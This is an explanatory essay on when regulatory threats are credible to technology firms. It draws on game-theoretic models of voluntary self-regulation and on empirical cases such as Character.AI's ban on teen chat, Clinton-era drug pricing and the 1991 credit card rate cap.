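# What makes a regulatory threat credible to technology firms

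## What is a regulatory threat, and when is it credible?

Technology companies sometimes change their products because of rules that no legislature has passed. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, an American service on which people talk with chatbot characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the company to lose about a tenth of its 20 million users as a result. No American law required the change. The company explained that regulators had asked about what teenagers might encounter in such chats. The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill, the GUARD Act, that would bar minors from companion chatbots.

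It is hard to tell how much the threat of a new law influenced Character.AI's decision. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes several suits against the company, at least one of them connected to a teenager's suicide, and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, into seven chatbot companies. The lawsuits and the inquiry gave the company reasons to act even if it expected no new law. The bill was only one day old and can hardly have prompted so large a decision by itself, though the company may well have expected something like it.

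A regulatory threat is a signal, open or implied, that binding rules will follow unless firms change their conduct. An enacted rule, by contrast, binds a company whether or not the company believed it would come. For example, Boston 25 News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 prohibiting a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature when companion chatbots interact with children. The law takes effect in January 2027, more than a year after Character.AI acted.

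A threat to enforce existing law differs from a regulatory threat because the company does not have to predict whether there will be a law. It has to judge whether its conduct breaks the law and whether anyone will pursue it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, for example, relied on existing consumer-protection statutes. In August 2024 TikTok committed to withdraw the rewards programme of TikTok Lite, a version of its app, from the European market, some months after the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) treats that commitment as the result of an enforcement threat. In practice, companies often face both kinds of threat at once, as Character.AI did.

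### Explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats

In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2006) studies legislators who threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless firms do as they ask. He bases his theory of these threats on ten case studies and a game-theoretic model, a formal account of parties whose best moves depend on one another's. He classifies the threats as explicit, implicit or anticipatory.

In an explicit threat, the official states both the demand and the consequence. At hearings on election disinformation in 2017, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the large internet platforms that "you have to be the ones to do something about it, or we will." In an implicit threat, the official leaves the consequence unstated. Richard Wiley, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, in the 1970s, pressed television broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable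 for children. They complied quickly, although he later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts.

An anticipatory threat is a threat only in a loose sense, because the firm foresees a rule and may act without anyone having made a demand. Álvarez Ugarte cites work by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell on companies that act before officials have taken any step, because they see opponents organising to ask for regulation. The aim is often to forestall regulation by acting voluntarily, so that lawmakers see less need for a rule. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary prudence.

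In Halfteck's account, a threat of any form has an inducement effect (a change in the firm's conduct before any rule exists) only if it meets two conditions. The credibility condition is that the firm does not take the threat for cheap talk, meaning words the speaker can say without giving anything up. The effectiveness condition is that the firm thinks enactment likely enough to matter. A threat can meet one condition but not the other. A senator with no allies may be sincere but unable to pass a bill, while a committee chair who could pass one may only want publicity. A threat is fully credible, meaning the firm believes someone will carry it out unless the firm complies, only when both conditions hold. How likely enactment must be depends on what compliance and the rule would each cost, which is a question for formal models of the firm's choice.

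### How a bill becomes law in the United States

American lawmaking makes the effectiveness condition hard to meet. A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate, the two chambers of Congress, introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. Most bills get no further. A committee that takes one up can amend it at a session called a markup and vote to send it to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Senate rules have also long let a minority block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, because ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors must start again.

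The GUARD Act shows that early support for a bill does not ensure its passage. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, after an amendment narrowed its scope. The full Senate had not scheduled a vote. The Kids Online Safety Act also won a unanimous committee vote that August, but as Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, the House had already passed its own bill, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

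Each of the 50 states also has a legislature and a governor, and can regulate companies that serve its residents. A firm can therefore still face new rules when a bill stalls in Congress. New York, for example, acted on chatbots when Congress had not. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can deliberately override state rules, which lawyers call federal preemption.

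Threats appeal to legislators partly because, as Halfteck points out, a legislator who gets her way by threat needs no majority, risks no veto and gives the courts no statute to review. He thinks this is illegitimate and concludes that the long-run damage to constitutional government outweighs the gains. Whether agencies should govern by threat is a separate dispute. But if a firm refuses to comply, the legislator faces all these obstacles, and a well-advised firm will already have estimated whether she has the votes to pass a law.

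### Commitment, reputation and anger

The legislator needs the votes, and the firm must also believe that the legislator will carry out the threat. Halfteck explains this belief by the legislator's prior commitment, reputation and emotional motives. Much of this reasoning comes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

Schelling (1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that many threats are hard to believe because, once they have failed, carrying them out only harms both sides. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents would rather not strike, and the employer knows it. The side making a threat can make it credible by giving up the freedom to back down. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

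His example is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. Saying that he will pay no more than $16,000 is useless, because the seller knows he would. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him a total of over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse to pay more, and a seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it.

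Legislators cannot make such bets, but they can make it similarly hard to back down by committing themselves in public. Schelling describes negotiators who make statements meant to stir up public opinion, so that conceding would do them too much damage. Several parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long chatbot use attended the GUARD Act markup. A senator who has promised a law in front of them would suffer politically for dropping it. Loopholes make a threat less credible, because the firm can see how the threatener might later explain away a retreat.

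Reputation can make a threat credible because someone who will face the same firm over other issues can argue that giving way now would weaken every later demand. It is unclear how far this holds. In the crises before the First World War and later over Berlin, states did not treat threats as less credible when they came from countries that had backed down before. Legislators deal with the same few technology companies year after year, so their records may matter more, but abandoning one bill does not necessarily ruin the credibility of the next.

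Visible anger can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would be against the threatener's interest. Schelling imagines a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10; he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Likewise, legislators who are furious with a company may press on with a bill even when doing so would hurt them politically, so a company that sees their fury has reason to believe the threat.

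Some legislators want the law for its own sake, so their threats are easy to believe without any of this.

### The promise inside the threat

Every threat of the form "change, or we will legislate" contains a promise: change, and we will not. If the firm expects the rule whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply. The economist Roger Myerson puts this as a subtraction. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, writes about military threats between states, but the logic carries over:

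force of the threat ∝ P(rule if the firm refuses) − P(rule if the firm complies)

The effectiveness condition needs a qualification, because a high probability of enactment moves a firm only to the extent that the firm's own conduct can lower it. In one hypothetical case, a firm puts the chance of a law at 60% if it refuses and 50% if it complies. In another, the figures are 30% and 5%. The first law is much more likely, but the second threat is stronger because complying lowers the chance of a law by 25 points rather than 10. A firm that thinks a rule is certain may still act early, but it does so to spread the cost of adapting rather than to avert the rule.

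TikTok's experience in the United States shows why firms may doubt the promise that compliance will spare them. To calm fears about links to the Chinese government, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, began storing US users' data by default on servers run by the American company Oracle. Congress legislated against the company anyway in April 2024. This may have been a broken bargain, or the concession may have been too small to count as compliance, or there may never have been a bargain. In any of these cases, other firms could conclude that concessions may not protect them.

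Legislators cannot easily guarantee that a firm that complies will be spared legislation. Schelling observes that being open to lawsuits helps a corporation, because it lets others rely on the corporation's promises. But a company cannot sue a senator for legislating after it complied. Senators also cannot bind their colleagues. In the week the GUARD Act cleared committee, for example, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a competing chatbot bill. Individual senators have even less control over state legislatures. Rules also apply to whole industries, so a firm that behaves well may still face a law that its rivals provoked. Character.AI said it was going further than its peers, but New York's restrictions on companion chatbots still followed.

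The two halves of the message, which Myerson calls resolve and restraint, are also hard to convey together. A threatener who plainly dislikes a fight will have trouble convincing anyone of his resolve. The legislator who wants the law for its own sake plainly doesn't mind a fight, so she will have trouble convincing firms of her restraint. They believe that she will act if they refuse, but suspect that she will also act if they comply. Myerson adds that voters tend to value resolve in their leaders more than restraint. He is writing about foreign policy, but a politician who campaigns against technology companies is probably also tempted to put resolve first.

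It helps if the firm knows exactly what would satisfy the threatener, but the economists Schelling and Myerson disagree about how precise the terms should be. Schelling wants precise terms tied to visible acts, with as little discretion as possible. Myerson prefers general principles that a fair-minded audience can interpret, because an adversary can meet precise conditions in an unforeseen way that is just as harmful. Myerson's concern seems more pressing for technology rules, because the firm usually knows its product far better than the legislator does and can find the gap in the wording first.

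### Public and private, formal and informal

How seriously a firm should take a threat depends partly on the setting in which an official delivers it. Álvarez Ugarte counts as a threat any word or act by which an official with regulatory power lets a firm know that its conduct should change, even if nobody mentions a rule. This broad definition includes guidelines and studies. He places such acts on two scales, from private to public and from informal to formal. An angry email to a company's lobbyist is private and informal. A president's remark to reporters is public but informal, while a working group's regular closed meeting is formal but private. Hearings and bills are both formal and public.

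He assumes, reasonably in his view but without testing it, that formal steps towards a rule, such as hearings, official requests for information or draft legislation, signal greater commitment and so are likely to influence firms more. Schelling's argument partly supports this. Formal steps use up time and staff, and public ones put a reputation at stake, whereas an official who threatens in private can drop the matter unnoticed. Two former Facebook executives whom Álvarez Ugarte cites, Katie Harbath and Matt Perault, recall that officials regularly made private complaints public to raise the pressure. But some formal steps require little commitment. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and many do so with no prospect of passing it.

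Most communication between officials and technology firms is also hidden from the public. Álvarez Ugarte coded 92 dated events from 2021 in a federal court's account of the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies, many of them over Covid-19 misinformation. Of these, 67 were emails, calls or meetings, 23 were public announcements, and only two were formal acts, a deposition and a request for information. The Supreme Court later found the record in that case inadequate, and one lawsuit cannot represent all dealings between officials and firms. Still, a company that has read an official's emails knows things about the official's resolve that outsiders must guess from hearings and bills.

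## How does a firm weigh a rule that may never arrive?

A firm that believes an official is serious still has to decide how much it would pay to avoid the rule. That depends on how likely the rule is, what it would cost, and how much the firm's conduct would change the odds. Economists have modelled this choice for decades, mostly for polluting industries. Their models are simple but help explain why firms sometimes respond to a weak threat and ignore a stronger one.

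### The chain of probabilities

Enactment is only the first step towards a rule that changes what a firm may do. The law then has to survive challenges in court and, if a state passed it, federal preemption. Finally, somebody has to enforce it. Suppose a firm gives a bill a 0.5 chance of passage and signature, the resulting law a 0.6 chance of survival, and a surviving law a 0.5 chance of enforcement. Multiplying these gives the chance of a binding rule:

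0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

A 50% chance of enactment therefore leaves only a 15% chance of a rule that binds in practice. The later steps also reduce the effect of anything the firm does to make enactment less likely. If a voluntary measure cut the chance of enactment from 50% to 25%, the chance of a binding rule would fall by only 7.5 percentage points.

Multiplying the chances of each step gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A firm that estimates each step in isolation will usually get the wrong answer, because the same events affect several steps. For example, a scandal that turns voters against an industry can help a bill pass, discourage Congress from overriding it and win the regulator a bigger budget.

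The error can be large. Suppose two political climates are equally likely. In a hostile one, each of the three chances is 0.8. In a friendly one, they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. But a binding rule has a 51% chance in the hostile climate and a 2% chance in the friendly one, so its overall chance is about 26%, rather than the 15% found by multiplying the averages.

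A change that strengthens a regulatory threat at one step can weaken it at another. A strict bill gives companies more reason to sue and gives Congress more reason to override it. Sponsors can make a bill more likely to become law by weakening it, but that makes it cheaper for companies to comply with.

A standard can sometimes influence a firm even when the regulator is too weak to enforce it. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) models a government that sets a quality standard but cannot enforce it. By assumption, customers value a good product more when the official standard is high, so a firm will bear a higher cost to meet it. But if customers cannot see the quality, the firm sells a poor product whatever the standard, unless it fears lawsuits or activists who might expose it. Customers of technology companies can rarely inspect how a product works,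 so private lawsuits may supply much of the pressure that a weak regulator cannot.

### When a voluntary measure pays

Once the firm has an overall probability, it can compare acting now with waiting. Let K be what the rule would cost the firm, and c the cost of a voluntary measure that might prevent it. The chance of a rule is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it. Because the rule would come later, the firm multiplies K by a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar due then. If the rule comes anyway, a share s of the voluntary spending may count towards compliance.

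If the firm waits, its expected cost is p₀·δ·K. If it acts, it pays c now and, with probability p₁, the remaining cost of the rule later. Acting is cheaper when

c + p₁·δ·(K − s·c) < p₀·δ·K

which rearranges to

c(1 − p₁·δ·s) < (p₀ − p₁)·δ·K

The left-hand side is the cost of the measure after allowing for the part that would count later, and the right-hand side is the benefit of lower odds. Myerson uses the same difference, p₀ − p₁, to measure the force of a threat, and here it is converted into money.

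Suppose the rule would cost $500 million, δ is 0.9 and none of the voluntary spending would count later. If the measure cuts the chance of a rule from 0.30 to 0.10, it is worth 0.20 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $90 million. If it cuts the chance from 0.12 to 0.08, it is worth $18 million. A $60 million measure would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

Timing and severity also matter. At an interest rate of 5%, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rule about two years away. If the same rule were ten years away, the $90 million benefit would shrink to about $61 million. If a ban would cost the firm $10 billion, however, even a two-point reduction in its probability is worth $180 million. A firm may therefore react to the threat of a ruinous rule even when most observers consider it remote.

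When a rule is certain to come, p₀ and p₁ are both 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the firm gains nothing by trying to prevent it. Preparing early can still save money. For example, changing a product's design before launch is often cheaper than rebuilding the product afterwards. If a $10 million change now would save $15 million later, that saving is worth $13.5 million today, so the firm should make the change.

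Voluntary spending can also count against the firm. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) points out that regulators choose how strictly to enforce, and may demand more from greener firms if legislation comes anyway. This would make s negative in the decision rule. If each voluntary dollar led regulators to demand another dollar, the $60 million measure would effectively cost about $65 million when p₁ is 0.10 and $87 million when p₁ is 0.50. Firms that doubt they can stop a rule therefore have a reason to hide how much they could do.

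### Firms that share a threat

Most rules apply to a whole industry, so each firm would like the others to pay for forestalling them. Suppose five firms each face the $500 million rule, and each can cut the rule's probability by 4 points by adopting a $60 million measure. If all five adopt it, the probability falls by 20 points. Each firm then gains $90 million for its $60 million, a net gain of $30 million.

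But a single firm's decision changes the probability by only 4 percentage points, which is worth $18 million to that firm. The gain is the same whether or not the other four adopt the measure, so each firm does better by refusing, and all five may refuse. One firm's adoption would benefit the industry by $90 million, but $72 million of that would go to its competitors.

The result changes if the effect depends on how many firms join. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Suppose that four of the five firms could together cut the probability of a rule by only 4 points, while all five could cut it by 20. If the other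 four have joined, the fifth firm can cut the probability by another 16 points, which is worth $72 million, so it should join too. But no firm wants to go first without knowing that the rest will follow.

An explicit target can also persuade some firms to act while others free-ride. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants total emissions cut from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target. Each firm would earn $64 under the tax, or $96 if they split the cut equally. If one firm makes the whole cut alone, it earns $84, still more than under the tax, and the other keeps its $100.

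Sharing the work is not stable, because either firm could raise its profit from $96 to $100 by leaving it all to the other. The firm left with the work would still rather do it and earn $84 than face the tax and earn $64. One firm therefore meets the target alone, although nobody can predict which. This is wasteful, because one large cut costs more than two small ones. With a stricter target of 12 units, the lone firm would earn only $36, no more than under the tax, so another possible outcome is that neither firm acts.

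The voluntary approach works in this example because each firm knows exactly what will trigger the tax. A firm has much more reason to act if it knows its own effort decides whether the industry meets the target than if its effort only changes the probability. This supports Schelling's preference for precise terms, at least where several firms share a threat. Technology companies seldom receive such clear terms. When a senator demands that the industry "do better," each company can hope that another company's improvement will be enough.

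### What it takes to keep campaigners out of politics

The decision rule takes the probabilities as given. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain where they come from by including the people who would press for the rule. The players in their game are a few identical polluting firms and the citizens who buy the firms' product and dislike the pollution. The game has three stages:

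1. The firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. They cannot reverse the cut later, for instance because they have built it into their production technology.
2. The citizens see the cut and decide whether to enter politics. Entering has a fixed cost, because they must inform themselves and agree on a strategy. If they enter, they and the firms lobby against each other, and the outcome determines how much further the government makes the firms cut.
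3. The firms produce and sell their goods, each choosing its output in light of what the others produce.

Maxwell and his co-authors solve the game backwards, because the firms make their first choice with the later stages in mind. In the third stage, any further pollution control lowers profits, so in the second the firms lobby against mandatory cuts while the citizens lobby for them. Each side spends until another dollar of lobbying would bring only a dollar of benefit. An earlier voluntary cut weakens the citizens' effort, since they gain less from further cuts. It also makes the firms lobby harder, since further cuts are more expensive than the first ones.

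In the first stage, the firms look for the smallest voluntary cut that keeps the citizens out of politics. The citizens stay out if

U(V) ≥ U(V + R) − m − f

where U is their well-being at a given level of pollution control, V is the voluntary cut and R is the further cut that they would win by lobbying. Their lobbying would cost m, on top of the fixed cost of organising, f. Citizens accept less than they could win because winning is expensive, and the firms can offer correspondingly less.

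As organising costs rise, firms make smaller voluntary cuts, because less is needed to satisfy the citizens. The cuts disappear once costs are so high that citizens would not organise whatever the firms did. They may also disappear when organising is very cheap, because firms would have to concede so much that they prefer to fight. Between these extremes, a better-organised opposition wins larger voluntary cuts without getting a rule passed. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with data on toxic chemical releases.

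When the firms cannot coordinate, free-riding narrows the range of organising costs over which they forestall regulation. They still forestall it when the required cut is small, because each firm knows that its own contribution decides whether the citizens enter.

This kind of bargain can leave everyone better off. Under fairly mild assumptions about lobbying, a voluntary cut raises the total cut that citizens would get if they fought, so if they still stay out, they must prefer what they already have. Maxwell and his co-authors conclude that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary restraint. They also conclude that governments should be wary of subsidising consumer groups, because firms that cannot keep these groups out once organising is easier may abandon voluntary restraint altogether.

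The assumption that firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts is more realistic for a new factory than for a software setting, because a company can restore a feature soon after the legislature moves on to other issues. Campaigners who expect this have less reason to stay out of politics, so a technology company may have to offer something harder to reverse, such as a contract or an outside audit, to get the same benefit.

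### Why a likelier rule can produce less effort

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that a more likely rule does not simply lead to more voluntary effort. They separate the chance that an advocacy group starts a campaign from the chance that its bill then passes. Their finding complicates the view that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, which several scholars argue in the literature reviewed by Segerson (2018) in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*.

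Their model is easier to follow in round numbers. Let the bill require 50 units of clean-up, each worth 1 to the advocacy group, and let z units cost the industry z²/100. The group must spend k to start a campaign, and the bill then passes with probability ρ. The group stays out if the industry has already cleaned up at least 50 − k/ρ units. The industry will do that much only if it costs less than the risk of the full rule, which would cost 25. With k set at 5, the industry's choice looks like this:

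| Chance the bill passes | Clean-up needed to keep the group out | Cost of that clean-up | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Acts voluntarily |
| 50% | 40.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 44.4 | 19.8 | 22.5 | Acts voluntarily |

When the bill is unlikely to pass, the industry can satisfy the group with a small concession. At even odds, the group wants much more, while the industry still has a good chance of escaping the rule. When the bill is nearly certain to pass, the industry prefers to do almost everything the rule would require, because the group will accept slightly less to avoid the cost of a campaign. The decision rule still holds, but c is no longer fixed, because the concession needed to forestall a rule grows as the rule becomes more likely.

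The industry may also not know how much a campaign would cost the group. In one of Lyon and Maxwell's simulations, this uncertainty leads the industry to do more, as insurance against a group that can organise cheaply. In another, where even a typical group is expensive to satisfy, the industry does less and hopes for a weak opponent.

An issue might bring voluntary action from companies early on, then a quiet period, then another burst of action as a law approaches. If so, a company that stops making concessions as a bill gains support may still take the bill seriously but have concluded that concessions now cost more than the risk.

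### Striking a bargain and doing just enough

Firms can also negotiate with the regulator directly. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. An agreement can reduce the firm's compliance costs, because it allows more flexibility, as well as the regulator's administrative costs. When the model has a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to cut pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement may achieve the best level of pollution control for society, but it is not guaranteed to.

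On the earlier figures, if an agreement would remove a 30% chance of the $500 million rule entirely, the firm should accept any terms that cost it less than $135 million. If the chance of the rule is 60%, the limit rises to $270 million. The regulator can ask for more because the firm has more to lose if talks fail. When several firms are involved, free-riding makes agreement less likely.

An agreement with an agency is worth less to a firm if the agency cannot bind Congress or the states, because they could still impose the rule. If the agreement reduced the chance of the rule from 30% to 20% instead of to zero, the firm would pay at most $45 million for it.

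A regulator may not need to strike a bargain if firms can work out what would satisfy it. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, study two firms competing for an investor's money. Each firm decides how accurate its public reports will be, and a regulator acting for the investor can impose full disclosure at some cost. The threat is credible only if the investor's gain from the rule exceeds that cost. This test is narrower than Halfteck's conditions because it concerns only whether the regulator would want to carry out the threat.

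The firms can avoid the rule by voluntarily disclosing enough that the remaining gain from imposing it no longer exceeds the cost. Suppose full disclosure would be worth $100 million to investors and imposing it would cost $30 million. Once the firms have provided $70 million of that value, the rule is no longer worth imposing. If imposing it cost only $10 million, they would have to provide $90 million. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms usually disclose just enough to deter the rule. With safer investments, however, one firm may disclose everything because a good report is likely and will attract the investor's money. In that case, investors are better off under the threat than under the rule.

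In many cases, firms can deter the rule only if one reports more accurately and the other free-rides. It may then be enough for the largest firms to act, but they have to agree on who will bear the burden. Dutch property funds never agreed on this. Their regulator invited them to write their own disclosure standards, provided that at least 75% took part, but they tried for five years without a satisfactory result. Hedge funds also failed to avert regulation. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that regulation was coming and that the only question was whether the funds or the government would supply it. The United States and Europe both later passed laws.

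If firms usually do just enough to avoid regulation, a credible threat will tend to produce limited concessions rather than the conduct lawmakers would prefer, and voluntary measures will be fragile. Firms must offer more when regulating becomes easier, for example when a legislature can copy a tested foreign law.

### What else the firm could do

The decision rule compares a voluntary measure with doing nothing, but firms have other options, most obviously lobbying. Suppose that spending $20 million on lobbying would cut the chance of the $500 million rule from 0.30 to 0.15. That reduction would be worth $67.5 million, for a net gain of $47.5 million. The $60 million voluntary measure, which cuts the chance to 0.10, has a net gain of only $30 million, so a firm that had to choose one would lobby.

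Lobbying might also make the voluntary measure no longer worthwhile, because there is less risk left to remove. But the two can also reinforce each other, since a lobbyist may find it easier to argue against a law when the company already has its own safeguards. Maxwell and his co-authors include lobbying in their second stage. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) goes further by making both the severity of the threatened law and its probability depend on the political contest. A company may therefore lobby against a bill because it believes the threat, so its opposition does not show that it considers the bill empty.

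A firm can also try to delay the rule. Postponing the $500 million rule from two years away to ten would reduce its present cost by roughly a third, even if the rule were certain to arrive. Voluntary measures can delay a rule because officials may wait to see whether they work. In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

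Some environmental rules are practical only if firms have already invested in lowering the cost of compliance. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1998) shows that a firm may deliberately withhold this investment so that the regulator has to drop the rule. In such a case, a firm that takes the threat seriously invests less than it would have without the threat.

A firm can also withdraw its product from a state. If withdrawing would cost $200 million, the firm will never pay $500 million to comply with that state's law. Its maximum loss is then $200 million, so cutting the risk by 20 points is worth $36 million rather than $90 million. Moving the headquarters achieves less, because many technology rules apply wherever a company has users. Merely threatening to leave may help, since a legislature that fears losing jobs or services may weaken its bill.

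Some firms have little reason to forestall a rule because its net cost to them is low or even negative. A large company, for example, may welcome a requirement that costs its smaller rivals more, or prefer one federal law to many state ones.

Even a firm that wants to avoid the rule has only rough estimates of how likely the rule is with and without a voluntary measure, and its decision depends on the difference between them. If the firm knows only that the chance of the $500 million rule is between 10% and 30%, and has no idea how far the measure would lower it, the measure could be worth anything from nothing to $135 million. Better information about bills, elections and regulators is therefore valuable before the firm commits to any response.

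## Do firms change their conduct before a rule exists?

The formal models describe how a calculating firm should respond to a threat, but data are needed to test whether real firms respond that way. Researchers cannot observe how a company would have behaved without the threat, and threats tend to arrive when customers, journalists and courts are already pressing an industry to change. Most researchers therefore compare firms facing the same threat and check whether those with more to lose changed more.

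### Toxic chemicals and environmental groups

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model of firms and citizens on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1988 and 1992. They compared states, using membership of environmental groups as a sign of how easily citizens could organise. Releases fell faster in states with larger memberships, as the model predicts, and in states that started with higher emissions, where citizens had more to gain from a rule.

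Both results fit the theory, but both have other explanations. A state with high emissions probably has more cheap cuts left to make. Environmental groups sue polluters and organise boycotts as well as lobbying for laws, and a state where they have many members may elect officials who enforce existing rules more strictly.

Two federal policies complicate matters further. Since the late 1980s, the law had required factories to publish their toxic releases, which could embarrass them whether or not a bill was pending. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut these 17 chemicals voluntarily. Both applied in every state but probably had more effect in states with more campaigners to use the published figures.

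Membership therefore measures organised pressure in general, not just the threat of a new law. A better test would compare states that have similar memberships but differ in whether a toxic-chemicals bill is pending.

### Drug prices during the Clinton health reform

Drug pricing is a better test because the threat rose and fell within a few years, largely for reasons unrelated to any one company's conduct. Bill Clinton campaigned for president in 1992 on health reform. In January 1993 he put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force to design it, and leaks that spring indicated that its plan would control drug prices. The plan he presented in September relied instead on the bargaining power of large buyers. Congress shelved it a year later.

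Investors took the threat seriously. Ellison and Mullin (2001) estimate in *Gradual Incorporation of Information* that drug companies' share prices fell 52.3% relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993.

Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined whether the companies changed their conduct too. They collected list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996, along with the prices that buyers actually paid for antibiotics. They then ranked companies by how much price regulation would hurt them, using two measures:

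- **Sales to the elderly.** The reform would have made Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the world's largest buyer of drugs.
- **Remaining patent life.** A company whose patents had many years to run had more future profit to protect.

Drug companies that were more vulnerable to regulation did more to forestall it. They were more likely to increase their political contributions and to raise prices by the same percentage as one another during 1993. An earlier working paper, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, also linked slower price increases to longer patent lives and rising political contributions.

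The common price increase looks like a way to prevent free-riding. The industry's trade association had asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that its members could agree to keep price increases in line with inflation. The department refused, but the companies seem to have coordinated anyway.

It is harder to say how much the threat lowered prices overall. According to The Incidental Economist, drug prices had been growing at three times the rate of inflation, but by 1993 their growth had slowed to almost exactly the rate of inflation. Ellison and Wolfram acknowledge that changes in demand or industry structure could also explain the slowdown. Their comparison between companies is better evidence that the threat mattered, although it does not show how much of the slowdown the threat caused.

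Companies could also hold down their list prices without helping every buyer equally. List prices were public but negotiated discounts usually were not, so a politician who watched only list prices could have misjudged how much some buyers were saving. Among the antibiotics in both datasets, changes in list prices correlated strongly with changes in what drugstores paid (0.72) but weakly with changes in what federal facilities paid (0.23).

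The threat also significantly reduced drug companies' spending on research and development, according to *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending*. No official had demanded these cuts, but companies that expected lower prices for future drugs had less reason to develop them.

The episode does not show that price restraint defeated the reform. Ellison and Wolfram themselves point out that it failed for many reasons.

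### Credit card rates

In November 1991 the Senate voted overwhelmingly to cap credit card interest rates at 14%, but the proposal died within six business days of first appearing. Such a short episode makes it easier to link movements in share prices to the threat.

Stango (2003), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that card issuers' shares fell relative to the market when the threat of regulation appeared. When issuers later cut their rates, their shares did significantly better than after similar cuts at other times. In a working paper of the same title, Stango (2002) also found that larger and more politically visible issuers cut their rates more, and that a cut by one issuer raised its rivals' share prices.

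The gain to rivals is the most informative result. A price cut is normally bad news for competitors because it may take their customers. If their shares rise instead, investors probably think the cut has made a cap less likely, which would help every issuer.

Interest rates generally were falling in late 1991, so card rates might have fallen somewhat anyway. That would not easily explain why rivals' shares rose in response to these cuts but did not respond the same way to similar cuts at other times. Investors believed that the cuts reduced the risk of a cap, but they may have been wrong.

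Oil companies may have behaved similarly during the price shocks of the late 1970s. Ellison and Wolfram cite work by Erfle and McMillan, who found that large American oil companies lowered the price of home heating oil, relative to oil for electric utilities, when television news covered the shocks heavily. Voters would see this concession. In both industries, the companies that responded most were the ones politicians were most likely to notice.

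### Carbon disclosure under the Clean Power Plan

An agency's proposal can be a more credible threat than a bill, because the agency may be able to issue the rule without a new vote in Congress. In June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It issued the final rule in August 2015, but lawsuits and a change of president kept the rule from taking effect.

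The policy scholar Lily Hsueh studied how fully companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest by revenue, disclosed their carbon emissions and management to a voluntary scheme, the Carbon Disclosure Project, between 2011 and 2015. She summarises her results in The Regulatory Review's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*. She measured disclosure with a score out of 100. American and foreign companies had roughly equal average scores from 2011 to 2013, but the American companies pulled ahead in 2014.

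The response was concentrated in companies that already had an executive in charge of climate issues. After the proposal, American companies with such an executive were about twice as likely to take part in voluntary disclosure. Among companies that disclosed, those with such an executive gained almost 14 points more than those without. Hsueh attributes this to disclosure being cheaper for companies that already had the staff to do it.

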